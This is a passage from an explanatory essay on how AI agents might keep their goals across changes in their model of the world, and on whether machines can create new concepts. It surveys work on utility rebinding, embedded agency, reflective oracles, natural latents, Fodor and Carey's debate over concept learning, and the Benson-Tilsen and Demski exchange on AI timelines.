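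Suppose the designers do find the carbon atoms. Carbon-14 atoms form the same bonds as ordinary carbon but have two extra neutrons. An agent that received its goal before it knew about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts toward that goal, which is the same problem as the dim lamp. The entry calls the task of restating a goal in new terms utility rebinding, and says that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. The agent could ask its programmers, but if it thinks of them as things made of classical atoms, it may no longer be able to identify them in its new model. According to the entry, the problem will probably arise well before a machine discovers new physics, since an agent might find a more efficient way to represent the diamonds it already knows about.

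Pärnpuu (2016), a philosophy student at the University of Tartu, doubted that this is a single problem. His *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* separated changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another. He also considered goals whose object turns out not to exist, such as finding a sister one doesn't have. His division exposes a weakness in de Blanc's method, which always returns the best available match. An agent with the goal of collecting phlogiston would probably collect hydrogen, as Priestley might have done, when it may be better to conclude that there is nothing to collect. Pärnpuu added that engineers had so far avoided the issue by stepping in whenever a model needed to change. The issue becomes pressing once an agent revises its ontology in ways its developers did not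 foresee.

### An agent inside the world it models

Soares and Fallenstein paired ontology identification with the problem that no one had worked out what ideal learning would be for an agent that is part of the world it has to learn about. Every real agent is in this position, whereas AIXI observes its environment from outside, through a fixed channel, and needs more computing power than anything in that environment has.

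*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes several obstacles, one of which is the agent's size. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold an exact model of the whole, which would have to include the agent and its model. Every detailed hypothesis it can store is false, so the agent is misspecified from the start. Many mathematical guarantees for ideal learners don't cover this case because they assume that one of the hypotheses is true.

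Another obstacle is that knowing one's own behaviour can interfere with choosing. Suppose an agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. If it already knows that it will take the five, then the probability that it takes the ten is zero. A standard way to evaluate the ten-dollar option is to ask how probable each outcome is, given that the agent takes it:

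P(outcome | take ten) = P(outcome and take ten) / P(take ten) = 0/0

The calculation fails. An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that searches for proofs about the payoff of each choice. If it finds a proof that five pays better, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the statement "if I take five I get $5, and if I take ten I get $0." The argument is as follows.

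1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. It then takes the five.
2. The first half of S is now true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the program does not take the ten.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can establish this by examining its own code.
4. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb says that whoever can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can prove S.
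5. Given enough time, the program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five dollars.

More time to reason won't correct the mistake, because the program makes it by reasoning for long enough. But this is a fault in one way of formalising choice. People know a lot about themselves and still take the ten dollars, and Demski and Garrabrant present how people do this as an open question.

### What reflective oracles solve

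Self-prediction can also fail outright. If a program queries a predictor about whether it will output 1 and then does the opposite of what was predicted, any definite answer from the predictor is wrong. A similar failure occurs in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and the first player wins if the coins match. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, both programs run forever.

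*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) offers a partial solution. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

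For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, let p = ½ and let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were more than ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so 1 − q would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so 1 − q would be 1, also a contradiction. Therefore q = ½, which means the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability and the program outputs 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can handle all such questions consistently. They also proved that agents who use it to choose their actions will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

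An ordinary program cannot run such an oracle directly. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a program can approximate some reflective oracles, with estimates that eventually approach the right answer. However, no one can tell at any point how close the current estimate is.

Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to build an agent with a model of itself. Self-AIXI predicts how it will behave later and picks the best action given that prediction, instead of planning all its future actions. Earlier work assumed that such an agent could be among the agents it thinks it might be, and Wyeth and colleagues constructed a class of agents for which this is true. Their results about several players require every player to use the same oracle, an assumption they admit is hard to justify. The assumption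 is more reasonable for a single agent that models itself and its surroundings.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a universal predictor exists for worlds containing agents that use that same predictor. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why the original version of universal prediction fails in such worlds. The machines that generate its hypotheses cannot compute its forecasts. Giving those machines a conventional oracle doesn't help, because a predictor built on the stronger machines makes forecasts that they cannot compute either. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is one of its own hypotheses, and other hypotheses can use its forecasts.

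Kusum also proves that this predictor can learn rules that cover only part of the data. In one example, every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Earlier researchers had shown that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn the repetition, although a corrected version succeeds. The reflective predictor learns it too, along with rules that only set limits on the probabilities. Rules like these are closer to how concepts work, since a concept such as "acid" describes only some things.

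Reflective oracles therefore remove the paradox of self-prediction, but nobody can fully build one. They let an agent predict what it will do, but they don't give it a way to doubt its own concepts. They also don't preserve a goal when the ontology changes. Self-AIXI's goal is defined by rewards it receives as part of its input, and de Blanc rejected that kind of goal.

### Natural latents

A different approach is to look for concepts that any good ontology would have to contain in some form. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses but that are not observed directly, such as the bias of a coin. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever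 latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

The answer depends on two conditions. Write Λ for Alice's latent.

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring any one part of the container, and once we know it, knowing the positions of molecules in one part doesn't help us predict those in a distant part.

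Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent also meets the mediation condition, so it accounts for every connection between the two observations. If Alice's latent is natural, each observation alone reveals it, which means that the observations share this information. Whatever they share has to pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once we know X₁, learning it again adds nothing about X₂. The guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ alone must determine Alice's latent. The same goes for X₂, and together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

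The result still holds when there are small errors. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. One batch nearly always reveals the majority in the other, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a single fair toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

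This helps with de Blanc's first example. If the agent's goal is about temperature, a quantum model that makes the same predictions about two parts of the gas, and explains how they are connected, must contain enough information to recover the temperature. A goal about the path of one atom has no such guarantee, because a distant part of the gas contains no information about that path. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss goals, but their theorem suggests that designers should state goals in terms of natural latents where they can.

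The theorem applies only if the agents already agree on what they predict about the two observations and on how to divide the data into two. Interesting natural latents do not always exist, and those that do are usually only approximate. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not provide a way to find it in a particular model, and finding it is a large part of ontology identification.

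It also does not separate sound concepts from mistaken ones. Cavendish could have asked how much phlogiston remained in a partly burned lump of lead. If the lump had burned evenly, either half would give the answer, so the quantity is approximately natural. Lavoisier could calculate it from the amount of oxygen the lead had absorbed. The translation would work even though phlogiston does not exist. A natural latent is good evidence that a concept tracks something real, but the concept may describe that thing wrongly.

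### Whether practice has to wait for the theory

Soares and Fallenstein compared the state of AI with an early debate about chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but engineers now had an ideal to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same for general intelligence, but this section's results show that there is still no accepted rule for carrying a goal from one ontology to another, and no practical ideal for an agent that reasons about itself.

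They left open the possibility that somebody could build a powerful AI in the meantime. They acknowledged that applications have often come before theory, but argued that certain insights should come first where mistakes could cost lives. They even allowed that an agent that only optimises its own observations might become superintelligent. Their case supports the claim that people don't know how to build a general AI that will reliably keep the goals they gave it. It gives much less support to the claim that people can't build a general AI at all.

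A system might also learn the translation without being given a formula. *implications of automated ontology identification*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, presents a puzzle about this. Suppose a system learns from human answers to a narrow set of factual questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room, and then answers correctly in an ontology nobody foresaw. If the correct answers depend on human values, and the training questions left values out, it is unclear where the system got the information. One participant replied that it came from the assumption that a true boundary exists between the cases. Another possible answer is that the boundary need not cover everything, so the system could settle the clear cases and refer the unclear ones to people. The puzzle is a good reason to doubt that narrow data would be enough, but it has less force against a system trained on a large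 body of human writing, which contains much about what people value.

People also manage some of this translation without a theory. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who stops believing in God but keeps helping the poor because she cares about the common good. Nobody has written down the rule she follows. Training might produce a similar ability in a machine, but without a theory its makers would have no independent standard for judging whether it had kept the right goals.

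## The view that a learning method is missing: creating concepts rather than reusing them

De Blanc's agent already had a better model of the world and needed a way to carry its goal over to that model. Some critics see a harder problem in an earlier step, creating the concepts that the better model uses. They argue that present AI systems reuse concepts people have made, and that machine learning still lacks whatever people use to make them. An older argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor implies that, in one important sense, no learner can create new concepts.

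### Fodor's puzzle

Psychologists used to study concept learning with cards. They would make up a word such as "miv", show someone a series of cards, and tell her which ones were mivs. She might guess that mivs are red squares, check the guess against the next few cards, and keep it or try another. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor pointed out that she can make this guess only if she can already think about redness and squares.

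1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what falls under it and testing the hypothesis on examples.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts she already has.
3. The correct hypothesis about a concept has to express that concept.
4. So the learner could already express the concept before she learned it.

Fodor allowed that people learn complex concepts, because someone can combine "red" and "square" for the first time. But he thought they can't learn primitive concepts, which aren't built from others. He also thought that few everyday words have definitions, so most of the concepts behind them are primitive. He accepted the surprising conclusion that people don't learn these concepts.

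AIXI-atomic is a learner of the kind Fodor had in mind, since no amount of evidence gives it a new basic kind of thing.

Some changes of ontology may need only a new combination of old concepts, plus a decision to treat that combination as a basic kind. Lavoisier could describe oxygen as the part of the air that a metal absorbs when it burns, and a chemist of Stahl's school would have understood the description. The puzzle is therefore less of a problem for explaining the history of chemistry than it first appears. This does not explain how a learner finds the right combination among an enormous number of useless ones.

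### Carey's answer: how children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey replied to Fodor in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Using counting as her main example, she argued that a learner can acquire a set of symbols first and give them meaning later.

Babies can represent quantities, but not whole numbers in general. Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002) let babies of ten and twelve months watch an adult put crackers one at a time into two buckets, then crawl to either bucket. The babies preferred two crackers to one and three to two, but they chose at random between two and four, and between three and six. They seem to keep track of no more than three separate objects. Babies also have a rough sense of larger amounts, so they can tell sixteen dots from eight but not from seventeen.

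Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers from one to ten, but at first the words are only a sequence of sounds to them. Carey calls such symbols placeholders. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed how little the words mean to these children by asking them for a certain number of toys. A child who can recite to ten may give one toy when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later she also gets two right, and then three. After a year or more, she can suddenly give any number she can count to.

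According to Carey, the child has by then linked the first three or four number words to small sets of objects. The child notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one object, and concludes that the rest of the list works the same way. "Seven" now has an exact meaning that neither of the child's earlier systems could express.

Learning to count adds a concept without overturning any. Carey also discusses children who have a single concept where adults have two, weight and density. These children say that a small crumb of polystyrene weighs nothing. In one teaching method, students look at pictures of boxes with dots in them. They learn to reason about dots per box, and only later apply that reasoning to how much matter is packed into an object.

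Fodor objected that the child must already be able to think "one more than" to conclude that each word stands for one more thing than the word before it. In that case she could already express the numbers, and she has only learned which words go with them. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) added that the child's evidence also fits a number system that starts again at one after some point, so noticing the pattern in three or four words can't fully explain how she learns the numbers. Carey may also have the timing wrong. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) told children how many things were in a box, added one, and asked how many there were now. Many children who could count out any set they were asked for could not reliably answer when the numbers were larger. They had apparently learned a procedure for counting before they understood that each number word stands for one more than the last.

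A computer model helps show what each side gets right. In *Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) gave a program basic operations, such as recognising a set with one member, removing an object from a set, and moving to the next word in a list. The program searched for combinations of these operations that matched how adults use number words, favouring short combinations. It went through roughly the same stages as children and then arrived at a general rule: if the set has one member, say "one"; otherwise take one member away, count the rest, and say the next word.

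Fodor is right about this program in the sense that its designers supplied operations that could express the rule from the start. But the program could not use the rule until it found it, and that difference is what matters for an agent that must act. Similarly, a neural network's design fixes which calculations it could ever perform, and training determines which of them it does perform. If every concept a network could reach counts as one it already had, Fodor's conclusion holds but doesn't limit what the network can come to do.

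The puzzle therefore reflects the lack of a good general theory of how a search for concepts succeeds. A learner that acquired a concept in response to evidence, and could not have expressed that concept at the start, would count against Fodor, but his supporters can usually argue that the learner could express it all along.

### What Benson-Tilsen means by creating a concept

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who writes online as TsviBT, thinks that children create concepts and language models mostly don't. In a 2022 essay, he suggested that people want general AI to help them understand things no one yet understands. A system that only passed on existing understanding would not do that.

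He calls an idea "originary" if the person who has it is the source of her own grasp of it. The idea doesn't have to be new to the world, because people can reinvent what others already know. He claims that children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves and then learn to attach the word "chair" to it, whereas language models and image generators take the concept from people. Carey's work suggests that the contrast is less sharp. Children copy the list of number words from adults but work out its meaning for themselves, so a learner can create a concept using a lot of borrowed material.

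*Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), another of Benson-Tilsen's essays, distinguishes several ways something new can relate to the rest of a mind. Most new ideas fit in beside the old ones, as a new word fits into a language. Others change many ideas at once, more like a change in grammar. His example is algebra's move from equations written in words to equations written in symbols, which changed how mathematicians did nearly everything else. He also calls this sort of change an "ontological shift".

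He doubts that quantum mechanics is a good example of it, at least for most people. Someone who learns quantum mechanics still uses Newton's laws for some problems and everyday intuition to catch a ball. If he is right, a mind can keep several ontologies and choose among them, rather than replace one with another as de Blanc's agent did. But it still has to notice when it is using the wrong one.

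In July 2023, Benson-Tilsen applied these ideas to language models in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He described their concepts as fixed and partial. A model can combine them in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, but it can't rework them to fit a new context. Further training would give it more partial concepts, mostly ones already present in the data, and would require far more examples than a person needs. He therefore expected even a model that never stopped training to lack the human ability to form and rework concepts quickly.

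Benson-Tilsen also explained why models seem to understand more than they do. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, we infer that she can recognise its structures in unfamiliar places and tell what would change if one property were removed. This inference is reliable for people because they can rarely produce such sentences without that understanding, but a language model can, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text. He concluded that when a model does something impressive, we should think more highly of the model and also decide that the task needed less general intelligence than we had supposed.

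### The dialogue with Demski

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen argued about this with Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, in a long written exchange titled *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski agreed with him about several weaknesses of language models. One model had explained textbook category theory with no errors Demski could find, but it made basic mistakes as soon as he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly unusual way. He had not yet tried this with models trained to reason at length before answering. He also agreed that models needed much more data than people to learn the same thing. He did not agree that these weaknesses were fundamental.

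Benson-Tilsen's main argument was that text leaves out most of the process of discovery, so a model trained on mathematical writing gets the results without most of the steps. "The discovery process isn't trained," he wrote. A mathematician publishes a proof but not the hundreds of failed attempts, half-formed combinations and abandoned hunches that came before it. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they thought, but even they could not observe most of what went on in their own minds.

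Demski accepted that a model could not recover an author's thinking just by predicting the author's text more accurately, but he replied that developers no longer relied on prediction alone. They also give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out long attempts, and train it further on the attempts that succeed. The failed attempts and changes of direction are then the model's own. Demski expected that a model trained this way to prove harder and harder theorems would at some point have to invent new abstractions as it worked to keep improving.

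This is a strong reply, and it means that Benson-Tilsen's sentence describes only part of how developers now train models. But he also argued that developers are limited in which tasks they can use. Evolution could favor a small change in the brain that helped only after twenty years of growing up, whereas a training task is usually short, has a clear measure of success and resembles many other tasks. A student who invents the notation of symbolic algebra may be slower on her first ten problems and much faster on the next thousand, so a training method that scores each problem separately will tend to discourage the invention. This is a limitation of present tasks, though, and developers could make them longer.

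Demski's main evidence that models already create concepts a little was an experiment by Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code, which had never appeared in its training data. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a name to things it could already represent. Fodor made the same objection to Carey, and it has the same weakness in both cases, because almost any discovery looks like a combination of existing parts once somebody has made it. Demski complained that people can always redefine creativity as whatever AI has not done yet.

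Benson-Tilsen and Demski came closest to finding the source of their disagreement when they discussed what a network could contain. Benson-Tilsen expected someone to object that one of the circuits a large enough network could form must do what human intelligence does. He answered that developers don't search through all possible circuits, but use a particular training method that reaches only some of them. Demski accepted this. His view required that the important abilities be within reach of foreseeable networks and that foreseeable training data select for them. He thought both conditions probably held, while Benson-Tilsen saw no good reason to think so.

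Demski also cited the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. The best entries reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Benson-Tilsen took this as confirmation that the models did much worse than people. Demski replied that he had once thought networks of this type could not learn even that much from so little text, and that the competitors had small budgets. The result counts against the idea that the networks can't learn efficiently at all, but learning grammar from less text is very different from creating a concept that nobody has written about.

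Demski's last argument was that AI might not need to create concepts at first. A professor might have a design for a thinking machine that would take graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could write the software in a few weeks, people could test every neglected idea about intelligence and quickly learn which ones work. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would even double the speed of the research that matters. He thought most people never have an idea of the necessary kind, and those who do usually reach it through long struggle, so more free time would not produce many more such ideas. This disagreement is about how quickly people would find the missing method, so Demski could be right even if present models create no concepts.

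By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. He had also separated abilities he had earlier treated together. He expected larger models to get considerably better at combining concepts they had learned. But he was unsure whether models could create new concepts from what they met while working on an unfamiliar subject, and he thought the answer might be "basically not at all". He expected size to improve this ability only a little, and deliberate innovation to improve it much more. The two of them were therefore closer than their forecasts suggest on the ability that matters most for noticing and replacing a mistaken concept.

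### What would change Benson-Tilsen's mind

Benson-Tilsen thinks the gap is mainly in algorithms and that more data would not close it. He compares hoping that it would to expecting a pile of steel to turn into a bridge. He said that in the next few years language models probably would not produce many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science without help, or match current models after training on 300 times less data. He later thought that 1,000 or 3,000 times might better express what he meant, which was a model that learns from about ten times as many books as a well-read person has finished by forty.

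The third prediction tests how efficiently a model learns, which is a different ability from creating concepts. A model could create excellent concepts even if it needed enormous amounts of data, and a model that learned quickly from little data might create none. The first prediction is the most relevant. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorted that year's AI results in mathematics into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and neither group requires a new concept. Federico Aschieri, in *What Is Creativity?*, similarly distinguished modifying known concepts, which he thought the best models now did extremely well, from creating new ones that are worth having for their own sake.

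Benson-Tilsen had once suggested a more controlled experiment. Researchers would remove everything about angular momentum, a measure of how much rotation an object has, from a model's training data but leave in the rest of physics. They would then see whether the model could learn to answer questions about angular momentum from a few examples and some time to think. He later decided that the test was unclear. Physicists developed the idea gradually, along with much of the mathematics they now use to express it, so it is hard to say how much to delete. The model could learn the idea from the remaining text if researchers deleted too little, but it would have to repeat centuries of work if they deleted too much. Having a model rediscover oxygen would raise the same problem.

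He was also wary of benchmarks in general, because making one requires short tasks with clear answers. The criticism is fair, but it makes his view harder to refute. His prediction about mathematical concepts is valuable because working mathematicians would judge the result by whether they used the concepts.

### Deutsch: creating explanations

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the missing piece is a philosophical theory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argued that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations. An explanation, in his sense, accounts for what we observe by describing what exists and how it behaves. Creating one often means proposing a new ontology. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, rather than by extracting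 patterns from data.

He illustrated this with the calendar. For most of his life, every year he saw on a calendar began with "19". The change to "20" did not surprise him, although he had never seen it happen, because he knew how calendars work. A system that only continued the pattern would have been wrong.

The example is a problem only for a crude kind of pattern-finding. A learner that prefers short programs, such as Solomonoff's universal predictor, would soon find a program that adds one each year, which correctly predicts the change to "20". Deutsch has a better point about where such programs come from. The universal predictor starts with every possible program, while a real agent has to come up with its hypotheses.

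Deutsch holds that general AI must be possible, because a brain is a physical system and a universal computer can simulate any physical system. He thought only one idea might be missing, because people and chimpanzees differ so little genetically. But he expected that idea to come from philosophy, since nobody could specify what a general AI program was supposed to do.

Natural selection is a counterexample here too, although nobody knows how to reproduce what it did. Benson-Tilsen granted in 2023 that a large enough simulated evolution would eventually produce general AI, but he expected a real attempt to produce almost nothing of interest. The shortcuts that made the simulation feasible might remove something evolution needed. This makes success without a theory seem difficult but doesn't rule it out.

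Deutsch judges a program partly by where its knowledge came from. If a robot walks well because an engineer designed most of its gait, the engineer created the knowledge. By this test, a language model that explains burning correctly gets no credit for the theory of oxygen. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman publicly asked Deutsch whether he would change his mind if a future model solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it chose the problem and found the answer. Deutsch said he thought he would. This is a very high standard, since no human has yet solved quantum gravity.

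### Smith: a system with something at stake

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, was more concerned with why an agent would care whether its present concepts were right than with how it finds new ones. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished judgment from reckoning, the skilled processing of representations, which he thought computers already did very well. Judgment is deliberate thought by an agent that is committed to the world itself and takes responsibility for getting it right.

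Smith called an ontology a "registration". Every registration leaves something out, so a system with judgment has to judge its own registration by how well it fits the world. Suppose a reckoning system sorts samples into metals and calxes, and one sample fits neither group well. The system might give each label a probability of one half. A chemist with judgment might ask whether "metal" and "calx" are the right groups, because she wants to know what the sample is and the labels are only her way of describing it.

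Smith gave neural networks more credit than many philosophers do. Early AI researchers had assumed that the world comes already divided into neat objects that a program could list. Smith thought the world is much richer than any such list, and he took the success of neural networks as support for this, since they work with fine details that have no names. But he saw nothing in the networks that distinguished their representations from the world they represented, or that made the difference matter to them.

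This requirement resembles concept access but adds commitment, since an agent could doubt its concept of phlogiston and still have no reason to find out whether it was wrong. The gap Smith describes is closest to a lack of embodiment, if embodiment includes having something at stake in the world. He did not argue that only living things could close it.

It is hard to say what would count against his view, because a system might behave in every way as if it had judgment without being committed to anything. But people can check whether an AI needs judgment in his sense to notice that its categories are failing and replace them with better ones. If an AI with nothing at stake did this regularly, such judgment would not be necessary for this ability. He could still say that the system lacked judgment, but the argument about whether general AI needs it would then have to rest on something else.

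### Byrnes: a learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that people can invent language, science and technology from nothing because of certain algorithms in the brain, which nobody has yet worked out. He expects future AI to use the same algorithms. The result would still be a kind of machine learning and would still benefit from more computing power, so he doesn't share Deutsch's view that philosophy has to come first.

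Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability in a way that people cannot, because the first stage of training turns what they observe directly into what they do. If the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same situation. A person who hears a word gets no instructions for moving her mouth. She may learn to say it, but only because she wants to, and people often choose not to imitate those they dislike.

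He illustrates how much this contributes with some guesses about a difficult proof. A model with random weights might produce the correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. After learning to predict text, the probability might be 0.1%. Training on people's preferences might raise it to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers might raise it to 30%. One can measure each improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability:

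text prediction: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

preference training: log₂(0.01 / 0.001) ≈ 3.3 bits

checkable problems: log₂(0.3 / 0.01) ≈ 4.9 bits

On these figures, learning to predict text accounts for about 95% of the total, which is why Byrnes describes later training as choosing among patterns the model already has. But the count doesn't show which bits involve a new concept. Most of the 156 bits go into just producing readable mathematics, and the last few may include the step nobody had thought of. Byrnes also warned that his description might stop being true if developers expanded later training enough.

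Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to be a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns a model of its surroundings, considers possible plans, and learns from rewards which plans are worth following. He compares it to MuZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go without being told the rules or seeing human games. MuZero developed its own internal representation of what it needed to predict in order to win. However, its designers chose the games, the legal moves and what counted as winning, and the rules of chess don't change during a game. Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to learn in an open-ended way, without people setting each new task.

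His diagnosis is the easiest of these to imagine testing. If language models trained further by trial and error began to build new fields of knowledge while relying less and less on human writing, then present methods would already contain what he thinks is missing. If the models improved only where human writing or a ready-made test could guide them, his diagnosis would look more plausible. Benson-Tilsen could accept either an algorithm copied from the brain or one discovered another way, but he expects it to require several deep ideas. Byrnes knows where he would look for them.

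## The view that scaled machine learning could produce the ability

Byrnes expects people to find the missing algorithm by working out how the brain learns. Others think people may not have to find it first, because training large networks on enough varied tasks could produce an agent that replaces its own mistaken concepts. People could then study how the agent does this. Four independent arguments support this view, and someone who thinks present methods lack something could still accept the last one.

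### Selection can find what nobody designed

Training changes a network's weights in whatever direction lowers its error or raises its reward, and developers don't need to know how the resulting abilities work. Suppose a model learns by trial and error to predict which deliveries will fail, and its records sort customers into "new" and "returning". But the failures depend on whether a customer lives in a flat, which can be inferred only from the addresses. The model will succeed more often when it drops the given categories and looks for others than when it refines its estimates for new and returning customers. Training makes successful behaviour more likely, so the model should learn to drop unhelpful categories more readily, even if its developers never thought about categories.

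Evolution is the usual precedent for this view. Understanding combustion presumably didn't help our ancestors have more children, so natural selection must have produced the general ability through much smaller failures, such as treating two similar-looking berries as the same when only one was safe to eat. If so, training data don't need to contain scientific revolutions. Some researchers think particular pressures on our ancestors, such as uncertain food supplies or a complicated social life, produced abilities like imagining alternatives. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) suggests that ordinary tasks might have been enough, if an animal had to succeed at a range of them on its first attempt because failure could kill it.

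However, selection can act only on differences that affect the score. If the old concepts never fail during training, an agent that could replace them does no better than one that couldn't, and it may do slightly worse because doubting one's concepts takes time. Write q for the share of training tasks in which a familiar concept fails, g for how much the habit of doubting helps in those tasks, and c for what it costs in all the others. Training favours the habit only if

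q × g > (1 − q) × c

Suppose, for illustration, that doubting a concept raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points when the concept fails and lowers it by one point otherwise. Doubting then raises the average success rate only if the concept fails in more than about 2% of cases. If failures are rarer, training could weaken the habit of doubting, even though the habit is valuable when a concept fails.

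Ordinary training text describes many failed concepts, such as phlogiston, but they are other people's concepts, and the text usually includes the outcome. A model that learns to predict such text learns about the replacement of phlogiston much as a history student does. Problems with checkable answers are closer to what is needed because the model's own approach can fail, but the problem's writer has usually chosen suitable terms already. And once training has taught the model to think about flats, the delivery task no longer requires it to replace a concept, so developers would need a steady supply of tasks whose categories mislead in new ways.

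Developers could probably write tasks in which concepts fail, or have AI systems write them. The objection doesn't refute the argument from selection, but reduces how much can happen by accident, because developers who build such tasks have already decided that the ability matters and have some idea of what exercises it.

### A model can revise a concept in its working text

A model may not need new weights to change a concept. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and they can use what they have written. For example, such a model might play atomic chess, a variant in which captures cause explosions, without having learned the rules. It might write that its knight is safe because a pawn defends it, then lose the knight and have nothing to recapture because the capturing piece exploded too. The model could then write that "defended" is a bad way to sort pieces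 in this game, list the pieces within range of a blast instead, and use that list to choose its next moves.

This would count as concept access, because the model would represent "defended" as an idea it had been using and might have to give up. This would also count as replacing the concept if the new text changed the model's moves. Such a change is plausible, given Dherin and colleagues' result that text in the context window can alter a model's calculations as much as a change of weights would. Introspection experiments address the separate question of whether the text accurately describes what is going on inside the model.

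The weights stay the same, though, so the new concept lasts only as long as the text does. Even during the game, the concept is only a few lines of text, while everything the model learned about ordinary chess is in its weights and continues to influence its moves. The user can save the lines for next time, but notes leave things out. A programmer and a model might spend an afternoon finding an odd arrangement of code that runs faster. The software then compresses the session into a summary to save space. If the summary omits the reason for the arrangement, the model may tidy the code and undo their work.

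Continual learning would address this problem. A model would keep learning after it goes into use, and new experience would change it permanently without destroying what it already knew. Preserving that knowledge is difficult because training a network on new material tends to damage older abilities. In late 2026 this was still a research problem, and people relied instead on stored notes, summaries of long sessions, and new versions of the model. A company could collect useful discoveries from one version and train the next on them, but people or separate software would then decide which discoveries to keep.

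People disagree about how much continual learning would add. One participant in the discussion after Benson-Tilsen's exchange with Demski thought frozen weights and the lack of lasting memory explained nearly everything models failed to do. In his view, people seldom have a large insight all at once. They remember a small success and develop it over weeks into something bigger, whereas a model loses the small success when the session ends. He also cited the observation that people tend to become more likely to solve a task the more time they get, while models level off.

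Benson-Tilsen thought this inference was invalid, because filling the known gaps, memory and continual learning, might still leave others. Another participant compared continual training to adding more training data, which had brought only modest gains, and thought models mainly needed to generalise better from few examples. Both replies are reasonable. Lasting memory would let a model keep a better concept and give it more time for a slow search, but that doesn't explain how the model would find the concept. The argument from working text still holds for a single task, but it is much weaker for a change like the one from phlogiston to oxygen, which took chemists decades.

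### Theorems about world-models

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that neither of Constantin's other requirements, a world-model and causal reasoning, needs a separate theory, because an agent that performs well enough on enough tasks must already have learned both.

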